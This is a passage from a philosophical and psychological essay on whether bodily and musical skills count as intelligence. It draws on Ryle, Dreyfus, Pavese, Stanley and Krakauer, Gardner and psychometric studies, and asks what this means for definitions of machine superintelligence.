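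In an earlier address, Ryle had described the view he opposed, which was that doing things "is never itself an exercise of intelligence" and is at best guided by a separate act of theorising. He called this the "intellectualist legend". Kremer explains in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context* (2017) that, according to the legend, people act intelligently by doing "a bit of theory" first and a bit of practice afterwards.

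Ryle's best-known argument against the legend is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out in several versions. Considering a rule is itself an act that can be intelligent or stupid. Someone might stupidly choose a rule that does not fit the situation, for instance. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of theorising, that act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

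Ryle's regress argument works only if people have to contemplate their knowledge before they can use it. The philosopher Carl Ginet replied that someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting that thought into words. Ryle's argument therefore refutes the claim that theorising comes before every intelligent act, but a skill could still consist of knowledge of facts that people can use without stopping to think about it.

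Ryle credits boxers and surgeons with intelligence, just as he does poets. In a passage that Hand quotes in *The concept of intelligence* (2007), he writes that a boxer's cleverness shows in how he fights. A boxer who planned superbly but fought badly, "a Hamlet of the ring", would be an inferior fighter and perhaps a brilliant critic. Ryle did not count every reliable movement as clever, though, because he distinguished skill from habit. A soldier who hits the bull's eye by skill can get near it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. Ryle also thought that there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are spheres of activity. If he was right, "superintelligence" can only be shorthand for a long list of superior abilities, including boxing as well as algebra.

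The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who also doubted that computers without bodies could match human intelligence, took a more radical view of skill. He compared rules to training wheels, which help beginners but must come off before they can ride well. With Stuart Dreyfus, he described five stages from novice to expert. Someone who is proficient sees what needs doing but still has to decide how, whereas an expert sees both at once and follows no rules. According to Carlotta Pavese's *Intelligence Socialism*, Dreyfus thought that a person absorbed in a skilled activity does not even need a mental representation of the goal, and his slogan was "intelligence without cognition". If he is right, bodily skill is intelligent but not cognitive, and any definition of superintelligence in terms of cognitive performance leaves out a kind of intelligence.

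Some experiments seem to support Dreyfus, because experts perform worse when they have to monitor their own movements step by step. But this shows only that one kind of attention interferes with expert performance. A pianist may stumble if she thinks about her knuckles, but not if she thinks about the shape of the musical phrase. Pavese cites work by the philosopher Barbara Montero in support of this reply.

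### Know-how as knowledge of facts

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, a view Ryle was thought to have refuted. On their account, Marie knows how to swim if there is some way of swimming that she knows is a way she herself could swim. Their argument was partly grammatical. "Marie knows how to swim" has the same form as "Marie knows where to find a newspaper", which is true when she knows a fact that answers where to find one. They concluded that the sentence about swimming works in the same way.

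Grammar is weak evidence here, partly because languages differ. French and Italian speakers can say that Marie "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing that never introduces a question. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's proposal have replies to each case, but Noë (2005) concludes in *Against intellectualism* that the two give no reason to take it seriously.

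A more direct objection concerns a non-swimmer whose instructor points to someone in the pool and says, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The non-swimmer now knows the right kind of fact but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that a swimmer knows the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which differs from knowing it by watching. Critics object that this phrase assumes the know-how it is supposed to explain. Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. Anyone who represents swimming in this way can swim, because she can perform every step and put the steps together.

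The theory does not imply that a system that knew enough facts would automatically have every skill. The pure reasoner, which has no physical skill, could know every fact about swimming that a manual or a film can convey and still not know how to swim, because it would not represent those facts as instructions it could carry out. Even philosophers who think that skill is knowledge can therefore agree with Ryle that reading about a skill is not enough to acquire it.

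### The patient H.M.

For decades, neuroscientists thought they had experimental proof, from a patient known as H.M., that skill and knowledge of facts are separate. Surgeons had removed parts of both his temporal lobes to relieve severe epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done the task before.

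Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time he did the task, which the usual account leaves out. They also cite a later experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave unfamiliar tools to patients with similar amnesia. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if someone explained every day what the tool was and how to use it. Stanley and Krakauer argue that nobody would call a tennis player skilled if the player needed constant reminders of what a racket is.

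Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a motor skill has two parts. One is knowledge of facts, which a player uses to select the right action, such as a drop shot when the opponent is standing too far back. The other is *motor acuity*, the smoothness and precision that come with practice. They deny that acuity is knowledge, and compare it to the way people get better at judging the angle of a line. Acuity is also not fully under voluntary control. In one experiment, people's movements adapted to a distortion even though the adaptation worked against what they were trying to do. By contrast, people exercise skills on purpose and can even get them wrong on purpose, as a clown does when pretending to trip.

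An obvious difficulty is that many skilled people cannot explain what they do. Stanley and Krakauer reply that a person can know a fact without being able to describe it. They imagine a punch-drunk boxer who can only swing his fists and say that this is how you fight a left-hander, but who still expresses a fact that he knows.

The case of H.M. supports a weaker claim than the title of their paper suggests. It shows that a person has to know what a task is before practising it, but knowing to "trace the star" is very little knowledge. H.M.'s improvement, which is what most people would mean by skill at mirror drawing, happened without his remembering anything about the earlier sessions. Their argument is stronger for tennis, where a player has to keep choosing between shots, and Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, supports it with research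 on athletes. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that the argument makes skill depend on knowledge only by first treating the two as different sorts of thing. Najenson and Fresco (2021), in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, think neither side has properly explained the variability of movement or what practice adds to a person's knowledge.

If Stanley and Krakauer are right, a concert pianist's skill is part knowledge and part acuity. Her choice of fingering and her decision to hold back a phrase come from knowledge, and the evenness of her trills comes from acuity. Acuity is roughly the part of motor control that is hardest to classify as cognitive, and they liken it to eyesight. A system could then have all the knowledge that a skill requires without having the skill.

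### Elitists and socialists

Pavese asks more directly whether bodily skills show as much intelligence as other skills do. She calls the view that they do not "intelligence elitism" and the view that they do "intelligence socialism". The names have nothing to do with economics. By a skill she means an area of learned expertise, so moving a thumb does not count, and she compares people who have reached expert level. She then sorts skills in two ways, by what they aim at and by whether they need muscles:

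| Kind of skill | How it shows itself | Needs muscles under voluntary control? | Aims at truth or knowledge? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Mostly in thinking | Usually not | Yes | Mathematics |
| Practical | In thinking or bodily action | Sometimes | No | Composing music |
| Intellectual | In thinking | No | Sometimes | Chess |
| Embodied | In bodily action | Yes | Mostly not | Carpentry |

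These categories overlap. Chess is intellectual because people can play it in their heads, but also practical because its aim is to win. Making assertions is theoretical because it aims at truth, but also embodied because speakers have to move their mouths. The dispute is about skills that are both practical and embodied, such as surgery, dancing and playing the violin, as opposed to skills that are theoretical or intellectual.

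Pavese distinguishes a strong and a moderate form of each view:

- **Strong elitism** holds that only theoretical or intellectual skill is intelligent.
- **Moderate elitism** holds that only theoretical or intellectual skill is *especially* intelligent.
- **Moderate socialism** holds that all skilled behaviour is intelligent.
- **Strong socialism** holds that the divide between the two groups of skills does not correspond to any difference of principle in intelligence.

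Moderate socialism contradicts strong elitism but not moderate elitism. Someone can consistently believe that a violinist's playing is intelligent and that a mathematician's proofs are more so. Strong socialism rules this out, although it does not make all skills equal. Solving a large Rubik's cube may take more intelligence than solving a small one, and dancers might happen to innovate less than mathematicians because of how their teachers train them. A socialist can also believe in a single general intelligence that people use in every kind of skill, rather than the separate intelligences for music, movement and so on that the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed.

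Pavese also thinks elitism matters morally. Other things being equal, people value intelligent behaviour more than unintelligent behaviour, so if elitists rank skills arbitrarily, they are likely to treat carpenters and embroiderers unfairly. This is a good reason to examine elitism carefully, but it does not show that the ranking is arbitrary.

### The argument from behaviour

Pavese's case for moderate socialism uses a thin notion of intelligence, one that concerns only how a person or system behaves. It runs as follows:

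1. Behaviour is intelligent if it is goal-directed, flexible and adaptive. Flexible behaviour changes appropriately when circumstances change, and adaptive behaviour changes appropriately in the light of experience.
2. Skilled behaviour is goal-directed. A clown who tumbles to amuse the audience shows skill, while a clumsy person who tumbles by accident does not.
3. Skilled behaviour is flexible. An opera singer can sing many roles, whereas the instinctive song of a wild zebra finch never changes.
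4. Skilled behaviour is adaptive. People have to learn skills, and experts go on improving.
5. Therefore all skilled behaviour, bodily or not, is intelligent.

The evidence for the fourth premise includes a 1959 study of factory workers who rolled cigars. Some had made more than ten million cigars over seven years and were still getting faster. In many tasks, speed follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in practice shortens the time by about the same percentage, so improvement slows but need not stop.

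Cigar rolling is an odd example for Pavese, because she also names the assembly line as the kind of repetitive behaviour that is "at odds with intelligence". The cigar rollers were certainly adapting, but their flexibility is doubtful. The argument works only if every skill has all three features, and some of her evidence shows them in different skills. She could reply that rolling cigars in the same way ten million times is closer to a habit than to a skill. That would save the argument, but a good deal of manual work would then no longer count as skill.

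The definition in the first premise also rightly excludes a simple thermostat. The thermostat has a goal in a very thin sense, since it keeps a room at a set temperature, but it can only turn the heating on or off and never learns. A thermostat that learned when a household gets up would be slightly adaptive, and it is unclear whether it would count, because the definition does not specify how much flexibility or learning is enough.

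A racing drone is harder to judge. Suppose a drone learned in simulation to fly through a series of gates, and its software stayed the same afterwards. It would correct for gusts of wind, and with varied enough training it could fly unfamiliar courses. But if it clipped the third gate on one lap, it might clip that gate in the same way on every later lap, and Pavese treats repeating the same mistake as a sign that behaviour is not intelligent. The drone is therefore adaptive only if past training is enough, without continued learning. The same doubt would apply to a chess program with fixed software, so it gives the elitist no reason to rank chess above flying.

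A surgeon easily meets a behavioural definition of intelligence. She finds an artery where the textbook does not show one, changes her approach, and checks the scans more carefully before the next operation. Her stitching also meets the definition, though an elitist might object that all the intelligence is in her decisions and that her hands only carry them out. Tying a suture has the same three features: it has a goal, the right tension varies with the tissue, and surgeons get better at it.

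The most serious difficulty for the definition is Blockhead, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead is a giant look-up table in which its designers have somehow listed a sensible response to every possible input, and the machine just finds the right entry. If an interrogator had only 100 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 50 turns would require a table covering 100^50, or 10^100, sequences of remarks. Nobody could build this table, but Block's argument does not depend on building it. Blockhead would respond suitably to each situation, and its responses could vary with everything that had happened before, so it might well count as flexible and adaptive even though it seems to have no intelligence of its own.

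Pavese accepts that Blockhead might satisfy her definition, so the argument from behaviour may show only that violin playing is intelligent in a sense that also covers a look-up table. But Blockhead does not support elitism either. A table of motor commands, with an entry for every possible history of readings from a robot's joints and fingertips, could play the violin beautifully, so good behaviour is no better proof of intelligence in a chess player than in a violinist. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same weakness, since a good enough table would score very highly on it.

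### What goes on inside a skilled performer

A stronger case for elitism would have to show that intellectual skills involve some mental process that bodily skills lack. Pavese considers thinking, conscious control, knowledge and abstraction as candidates.

Pavese argues that thinking may not separate intellectual skill from bodily skill. An intellectual skill consists of thinking and a bodily skill consists of moving, but the movement might still require thinking. Thought is generative, meaning that people can build endlessly many thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, and she says that skills are generative too. A carpenter, for example, can build endlessly many objects from a limited set of tools and operations. Many researchers explain the generative power of thought by its hierarchical structure, in which small units combine into larger ones, and Pavese finds the same structure in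 skills from music and dance to making coffee. She infers that skills involve thinking or something very like it.

This inference is weak because different processes can produce the same structure. A dishwasher's program has stages and sub-stages, but the dishwasher does not think. The hierarchy in a dance might also belong more to the choreographer's plan, or to a researcher's description, than to what happens in the dancer's head during the performance.

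An elitist could accept that skilled movement involves some thinking but insist that conscious, flexible thinking is what matters. Psychologists associate such thinking with executive functions such as planning. Pavese's main example is the American high jumper Dick Fosbury. As a schoolboy in 1963, he struggled to clear even the qualifying height with the usual technique, in which the jumper faces the bar. He worked out that going over backwards would make it easier to keep his legs clear, redesigned his run-up to suit, and won at the 1968 Olympics with the technique now called the Fosbury flop.

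Fosbury did much of this reasoning before he jumped, and a coach who could not jump at all might have done it for him. Pavese recognises this problem and adds a general argument. Almost every performance presents some difficulty the expert has not met before, such as new equipment or unusual weather. No expert can have a ready-made response to every difficulty, so experts must often invent responses as they go, which takes conscious thought. She rejects the objection that thought is too slow for this, because a cricket batsman has 0.4 to 0.8 seconds to respond to a delivery and people can make a voluntary response in as little as 0.12 to 0.18 seconds.

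It is doubtful that handling new situations requires conscious thought. A person can adjust to a slightly heavier ball without deliberating or having a stored response for that weight, because practice with other balls carries over. Research cited by Pavese and by Stanley and Krakauer shows that the motor system can adapt to new conditions even when this conflicts with a person's conscious strategy. Such cases suggest that bodily skill can be flexible without conscious thought, which undermines the argument from novelty.

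Pavese is more persuasive when she argues that intellectual skills are less conscious than people suppose. A mathematician may think hard about a problem, put it aside and find the solution the next day, having done the middle part of the work unconsciously. Pavese finds a parallel in athletes, who tend to perform better if they rehearse their movements in imagination. The parallel is not secure, because better athletes may simply rehearse more, but the example of the mathematician is enough to show that conscious control does not distinguish proving a theorem from doing a high jump.

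Bodily skills require knowledge, as intellectual skills do. A carpenter has to know about wood, and success in carpentry depends more on the outside world than success in mental arithmetic does. Psychologists also describe both kinds of skill using procedures of the form "if the goal is X, do Y", whether for solving an equation or returning a serve. This supports the claim that the two have similar components, but it does not show that the components matter equally in each. Precise movement may contribute much more to a violinist's success than to a mathematician's.

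Pavese concedes that theoretical and intellectual skills probably involve more abstraction than bodily skills, but denies that this makes them more intelligent. She argues that abstraction simplifies a problem by leaving out detail, so thinking about a particular situation in full detail takes more computation. Some roboticists reason similarly from the difficulty of programming a robotic hand to hold an egg, an observation related to what they call Moravec's paradox. But Pavese herself warns that harder tasks do not always take more intelligence. For example, adding up a thousand receipts is more work than seeing a shortcut, but we call the person who sees the shortcut clever.

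Abstraction is probably valuable because it applies widely. A theorem about triangles applies to every triangle, while skill with a violin bow is little help in planing a door. If abstract skills carry over to more new situations, moderate elitists could defend their ranking with Pavese's own criterion of flexibility. They would have to show that the skills they prize do carry over, which might be difficult for chess. This is still their best argument, and Pavese's point about computation does not refute it.

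Another argument for elitism resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' case for leaving out motor skills. On this view, proving a theorem depends only on intelligence, while hitting a hole-in-one also depends on strength and wind. Pavese replies that mental work depends on the body too, since sleep, mood and diet affect concentration. She is right, but her reply suggests that researchers should separate intelligence from bodily condition in both cases. We don't think a mathematician becomes less intelligent after a bad night's sleep, so we shouldn't think a violinist less intelligent because her arms are tired.

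### Aptitude and the meaning of the word

Hand, a philosopher of education, thinks that Ryle misunderstood the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". We can ask what a competent person is competent at, but it is odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. A child may show extraordinary intelligence in her first attempts at calculus, long before she is competent. Someone else may become competent only after unusually long instruction, which is no sign of intelligence. If intelligence were competence, every beginner would be stupid. Hand concludes that intelligence is an aptitude for learning activities that involve a lot of theory. Pavese reports that he also says anyone who counts non-theoretical activities as intelligent has changed the subject.

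Some of Pavese's evidence about language supports Hand. People readily infer from "She is a math genius" that she is a genius, but are less willing to infer this about a soccer genius. Pavese's web search for "manual dexterity" returned 5.4 million results, while "manual intelligence" returned fewer than 80,000. She takes these patterns as signs of prejudice, but Hand could take them as evidence of what "intelligence" means.

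Pavese answers that she is not changing the meaning of "intelligent", because she applies it to bodily skills for the usual reason, that they are cognitive. She thinks Ryle and Dreyfus did change it, because they wanted to call behaviour intelligent even if no cognition was involved. Her answer depends on her case that bodily skills are cognitive, which is convincing for the surgeon's choices and Fosbury's planning but less so for motor acuity, which Stanley and Krakauer do not even regard as knowledge.

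Hand's point about aptitude is harder for her to answer. Because she compares people who are already experts, she cannot distinguish a violinist who reached that level in five years from one who took twenty. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills accounts for this difference much better. But treating intelligence as an aptitude does not restrict it to theory, since Hand accepts that people have aptitudes for football and for musical instruments. Hand needs a separate argument for that restriction, and Gingell's reply to him, *The concept of intelligence* (2007), rejects both the restriction and the idea that intelligence is an aptitude.

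Ordinary English could not settle whether bodily skill counts as intelligence in machines. Hand himself distinguishes the sense of a word that children learn at home from the technical senses that researchers give it, and "superintelligence" has only ever been a technical term. The ordinary concept of intelligence may not be worth keeping even for its original purposes, and Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, asks whether educators should stop using it.

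### The pen and the knife

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that elitism seems natural because Western culture has for centuries treated skill in writing as intelligence and manual skill as "mere" skill. British officials introduced written civil service examinations in the 1850s to separate "mechanical and intellectual labour", and they identified intellectual labour with writing. By that standard, someone who describes a boiler's fault and orders the parts is more intelligent than the person who mends it.

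Pothos and Widdows ask whether using a pen or a knife is the better sign of human intelligence. They point out that people invented knives without pens but needed knives to make pens. They answer that it depends on the complexity of the task, not the tool. Repairing a heart valve with a knife would then show more intelligence than filling in a form with a pen, and writing a symphony would show more than slicing bread.

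Complexity is an attractive answer because it explains why neither intellectual nor manual work always counts as more intelligent, but it is not enough on its own. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers is complicated, yet Pothos and Widdows deny that a calculator is intelligent, because intelligence also requires generality and the ability to adapt. They also do not say how to measure complexity across different kinds of work. Someone who values theory could count the steps in a proof, while someone who values craft could count the forces a hand must balance to hold an egg, and each would conclude that their favoured activity was more complex.

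### With and without physical skill

A strong elitist would say that a superintelligence that cannot play the violin or stitch a wound lacks a useful tool rather than intelligence, like an architect who cannot lay bricks. On this view, connecting it to a robot with good enough control software would make it more capable but no more intelligent. A moderate elitist would say that it lacks some intelligence, but not the most important kind.

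For a socialist, the consequences depend on why the system cannot do these things. A brilliant person who has never touched a violin is not less intelligent for it, any more than someone who has never learned chess. Similarly, a system that has no hands, but would learn quickly if it had them, may lack only an opportunity. But excellent hands would not be enough for the pure reasoner, and if practice did not help either, a socialist would have to conclude that part of its intelligence was missing.

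Stanley and Krakauer's account supports a verdict between these two. On their account, the pure reasoner could know which stroke to play and when to play it, but it would lack acuity. Whether that is a lack of intelligence depends on whether acuity is more like thinking or more like eyesight, and evidence about amnesic patients does not settle this.

If Pavese is right that playing the violin is cognitive, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already covers bodily skill. Its "cognitive performance" would include violin playing, carpentry, surgery, dance and sport. A system hopeless at all of these would fall short in too many domains to count as surpassing people in "virtually all" of them.

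## Music, movement and general ability in people and machines

The disagreement over whether to call musical and bodily skills "intelligence" is partly about the word. But psychologists can measure whether people who reason well also tend to be good at music and movement. If they do, that might be a reason to expect the same of a superintelligence. The best-known opposing theory, Howard Gardner's, treats music and movement as largely separate from reasoning.

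### Gardner's musical and bodily intelligences

In *Frames of Mind*, Gardner (1983) argued that people have several fairly independent intelligences, which he later compared to a set of separate computers. The original seven were linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for telling apart things in the natural world. In *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, Gardner and Moran (2006) define an intelligence as "a biopsychological potential to process information" that people can use to solve problems or make things their culture values.

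White (2008), in *Illusory Intelligences?*, describes how Gardner decides what belongs on the list. An ability must first pass a preliminary test: people must use it both to solve problems and to find new ones, and it must matter in at least some cultures. Gardner then considers eight criteria:

- Brain damage can impair the ability separately from others.
- Some people, such as prodigies and savants, have it to an exceptional degree.
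- It has an identifiable core operation or set of operations.
- It develops in a distinctive way and leads to expert performance.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Psychological experiments support it.
- Results from mental tests support it.
- People can express it in a system of symbols.

Gardner wrote in 1990 that he had accepted candidate abilities that met all or most of the eight criteria.

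The core operations of musical intelligence deal with pitch, rhythm and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note. In Gardner's account, this intelligence begins with infants' first attempts to sing and culminates in composers' work. MDWiki's *Theory of multiple intelligences* describes the core of bodily-kinesthetic intelligence as controlling one's movements and handling objects skilfully. The study guide *Multiple Intelligences* lists dancers, athletes, craftspeople and surgeons as examples. Both intelligences involve more than good ears or strong muscles. Gardner and Moran distinguish information from sensory input, so a composer who had gone deaf could still have great musical intelligence.

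White objects that the list depends on Gardner's own values. Gardner excludes the ability to recognise faces because cultures do not seem to value it highly, but social life would hardly be possible without it. He also never considers skill at finding food or raising children, which people everywhere have surely valued. White finds the evidence from brain damage unconvincing too, because an injury that destroys an ability shows only that the ability needed that part of the brain. Seeing and moving one's left hand also depend on particular parts of the brain, and nobody calls them intelligences.

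Gardner has said that he chose "intelligences" over "abilities" or "gifts", and that a book called *Seven Talents* would have attracted less attention. That supports White's suspicion that the theory is partly a proposal about what to value. But Gardner also claims that the abilities are relatively independent of one another, which psychologists can test.

### Music, coordination and *g*

If Gardner is right, scores on tests of different intelligences should be only weakly related, with little sign of the general factor, *g*. For *Beyond g* (2006), Visser and her coauthors, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and a separate measure of general cognitive ability. Scores tended to rise and fall together, and there was a large general factor. The two tests most closely tied to that factor were a test of mathematical reasoning and,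 surprisingly for Gardner, a test from his naturalist domain.

Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical and bodily tests did not, nor did one of the tests of self-understanding. Visser's results therefore count against Gardner on most of his list but support him on music and movement, the two intelligences that matter most here. That support is limited because, in a sample of 200, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

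Ree and Carretta (1995), in *Correlation of General Cognitive Ability and Psychomotor Tracking Tests*, did find a link between movement and *g*. They compared 354 US Air Force recruits' scores on four written tests, of mathematics, vocabulary and reading, with their scores on three computer tests of coordination. In one, recruits used two control sticks to keep a circle on a picture of an aeroplane that moved around an ellipse. In another, they tracked a target while cancelling digits that appeared at random.

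The average correlation between a written test and a coordination score was 0.26, corrected for the fact that the Air Force had already rejected applicants with low written scores. Such selection weakens correlations among the people who remain. Height, for example, does little to predict who does best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

Ree and Carretta also estimated each test's *loading* on *g*, which is its correlation with the general factor. The average was 0.82 for the written tests and 0.34 for the coordination tests. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in scores that *g* accounts for, which was about two thirds on the written tests and about an eighth on the coordination tests. A second general factor, specific to coordination, accounted for about a third of the differences on the latter. Many psychologists had doubted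 that this second factor existed.

Chaiken, Kyllonen and Tirre (1999), in *Organization and Components of Psychomotor Ability*, found a much stronger relationship. They gave 161 young adults a wide range of mental tests and of coordination tasks that used joysticks and foot pedals. General coordination correlated 0.67 with working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, and 0.32 with skill at judging time. Working memory and timing skill were measured so as not to overlap, so together they account for just over half of the differences between people in general coordination (0.67² + 0.32² ≈ 0.55).

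The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. Ree and Carretta's 0.34 is an average for individual tests, each with its own peculiarities and measurement error. The 0.67 is for what many tests have in common, with most of those peculiarities removed. Many of the tasks that Chaiken and colleagues used also required people to follow two rules at once, which would demand a lot of working memory.

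The link weakened only slightly with practice, even though a familiar task needs less thought. When Chaiken and colleagues had people repeat four of the tasks until they had done each one seven times, the contribution of general cognitive ability fell from 0.71 to 0.65, while that of processing speed rose from 0.10 to 0.41. But each session lasted only about ten minutes, so this is weak evidence about a violinist with ten thousand hours of practice. The tasks also put little emphasis on strength, stamina, steadiness or dexterity, and surgeons and violinists depend heavily on the last two. Chaiken and colleagues suggest that these four qualities may be why people think of physical and mental ability as separate.

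Results vary between studies. In *Cognitive Constructs and Psychomotor Tracking*, Fosha, Blalock and Kass (2017) measured reasoning, working memory and reaction time, and found that only processing speed correlated with performance on a modern tracking task.

The largest study of musical ability and intelligence, *Genetic Pleiotropy Explains Associations between Musical Auditory Discrimination and Intelligence* (Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014), tested 10,500 Swedish twins on intelligence and on telling apart rhythms, melodies and pitches. Correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.23 to 0.42. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if one twin's ear for pitch predicts the other's intelligence better in identical pairs, shared genes probably contribute to the link. Mosing and colleagues concluded that shared genetic influences could explain the link,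 and that neither upbringing nor individual experience contributed significantly to it.

A later study, *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition*, found that genetic scores associated with cognitive performance also predicted musical achievement and musical discrimination. The coefficients were small, at 0.12 to 0.16, and correspond to roughly 1% to 3% of the differences between people. Musical and general ability therefore seem to overlap, but IQ alone would be a poor guide to whether someone can sing in tune.

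### Gottfredson's objection and Gardner's reply

In *Schools and the g Factor*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, the psychologist Linda Gottfredson argues that Gardner's intelligences either depend on *g* or are not cognitive at all. She relies on John Carroll, one of the psychologists behind CHC theory, who reanalysed more than 450 studies and called the eight broad abilities he found different "flavors" of *g*. Four of Gardner's intelligences, including the musical one, correspond to abilities on Carroll's list, but bodily-kinesthetic intelligence does not. Gottfredson thinks it mostly reflects physical strengths such as hand-eye coordination. These are useful, she writes, but do not help a person "apprehend the world".

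This boundary between music and movement is hard to justify from the correlations. If an ability counts as cognitive because it correlates with *g*, then keeping a circle on a moving aeroplane qualifies about as well as telling two pitches apart. Gottfredson could reply that abilities should be classified by their purpose, and that we use hearing to learn about the world and movement to change it. But people also learn about the world by moving, as a carpenter does when testing a joint.

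Gottfredson also points out that Gardner admits the people he chose to exemplify the eight intelligences probably all had IQs above 120, roughly the top tenth of the population. This may show less than she thinks, because those people were famous, and a high IQ may help a dancer run a company or attract patrons without improving the dancing.

Gardner and Moran were answering another critic, Lynn Waterhouse, but their replies apply to Gottfredson too. They object that written tests measure linguistic and logical ability, whatever else they are meant to measure. A fair test of bodily intelligence would involve moving, and one of interpersonal intelligence would involve dealing with people. They add that the intelligences are only *relatively* independent, and that correlations between them might arise because they work together.

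The complaint about written tests is reasonable, but it does not apply to Ree and Carretta's coordination tests. Recruits took these with control sticks, although they did have to understand the instructions. The second reply makes the theory too easy to defend. If low correlations are taken as evidence that the intelligences are independent and high ones as evidence that they cooperate, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

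The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, since Gottfredson accepts that Gardner denies only the supremacy of *g*, not its existence. In 2024 Gardner wrote in *The "Science" of Human Intelligence*, on Multiple Intelligences Oasis, that he had never wanted to bury IQ, only to praise the other intelligences.

### From people to machines

Even a perfect correlation between reasoning and musical ability in people would not show that a machine with one must have the other. Among cars, powerful engines and good brakes tend to go together because manufacturers put both in their expensive models, but someone could still build a car with a powerful engine and no brakes. If musical ability and intelligence go together in people because the same genes affect both, as the study of Swedish twins suggests, that explanation does not apply to a machine, which has no genes.

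Findings about *why* abilities go together may be more useful. If coordination in people depends on working memory because an unfamiliar task requires them to keep several rules in mind, a robot learning such a task would need some way to do the same. A system that reasoned well would probably already have one. It would still need whatever else coordination requires. In the study by Chaiken and colleagues, almost half of the differences between people in coordination were unrelated to the mental abilities measured.

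The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar point about IQ tests in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, but that doesn't show that they match people overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that performance on such tests correlates, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity in one species, humans.

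### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as a capacity to achieve goals. They call an intelligence *familiar* if it resembles typical human intelligence in behavior or internal workings, and *strange* if it does not. An octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either. They expect AI systems to remain superhuman at some tasks while still making errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle.

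One objection to treating the human level as a fixed point on a scale is that the standard shifts. People stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. Another objection is that the standard favours whatever humans happen to be good at. We learn languages easily, but our working memory is small, our arithmetic is slow, and we can't detect electric fields in water as some fish can.

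Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that any scale would be arbitrary. Suppose a researcher divides cognition into types of task, gives each type a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another researcher could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number. They think vision and grasping with five fingers both require intelligence, but that nothing determines how much either should count compared with solving verbal puzzles. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem.

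Chilson and Schwitzgebel would therefore abandon the usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They think a more likely outcome is what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, which far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. They expect people to stay ahead at something as long as machines are built differently from us.

That prediction does not follow from the rest of the argument. A system with a different design is likely to have uneven abilities, but all of them could still be above the human level. A chess grandmaster may be much better at openings than at endgames and still play both better than a beginner.

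Their advice about testing is sounder. Neither a bizarre failure at one task nor a high score on one kind of test proves whether a system has great general intelligence. A system that stumbled through every piano piece might still be extremely intelligent, and we could infer very little about its piano playing from its results in mathematics.

### "Smarter than humans"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in 2017, arguing in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, he wrote, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also thinks that people reason with their whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system, so a silicon mind would inevitably think differently.

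The computer scientist Ed Felten answered him with a baseball analogy in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field takes several distinct skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is clearly better at it than Felten because they all surpass him in each of these skills. Similarly, a machine could be more intelligent than a person by being superior in every dimension of intelligence.

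Some invented scores show why this also answers the objection about arbitrary weights, and where the answer stops working:

| | Mathematics | Composing | Playing the violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| System B | 100 | 100 | 0 |

System A scores higher than the person however the three skills are weighted. System B scores higher if they count equally, with an average of about 67 against 5. But if the violin counted for 98% and the other skills for 1% each, System B would score 2 and the person would still score 5. Those weights would be unreasonable, but Felten's argument was supposed to avoid the need to judge which weights are reasonable.

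So Felten refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything, but he does not show that the phrase will apply to any particular machine. If bodily skill is one of the dimensions of intelligence, a system without it could never be smarter than people in his sense, however good it was at everything else. A commenter on his article objected that we know the component skills of playing center field but may not understand the components of intelligence as well.

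Kelly also argues against System A that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist would. He compares minds with industrial machinery. Different machines can outrun, outlift and outcut a person, but after two hundred years no single machine can beat an average human at everything that person does.

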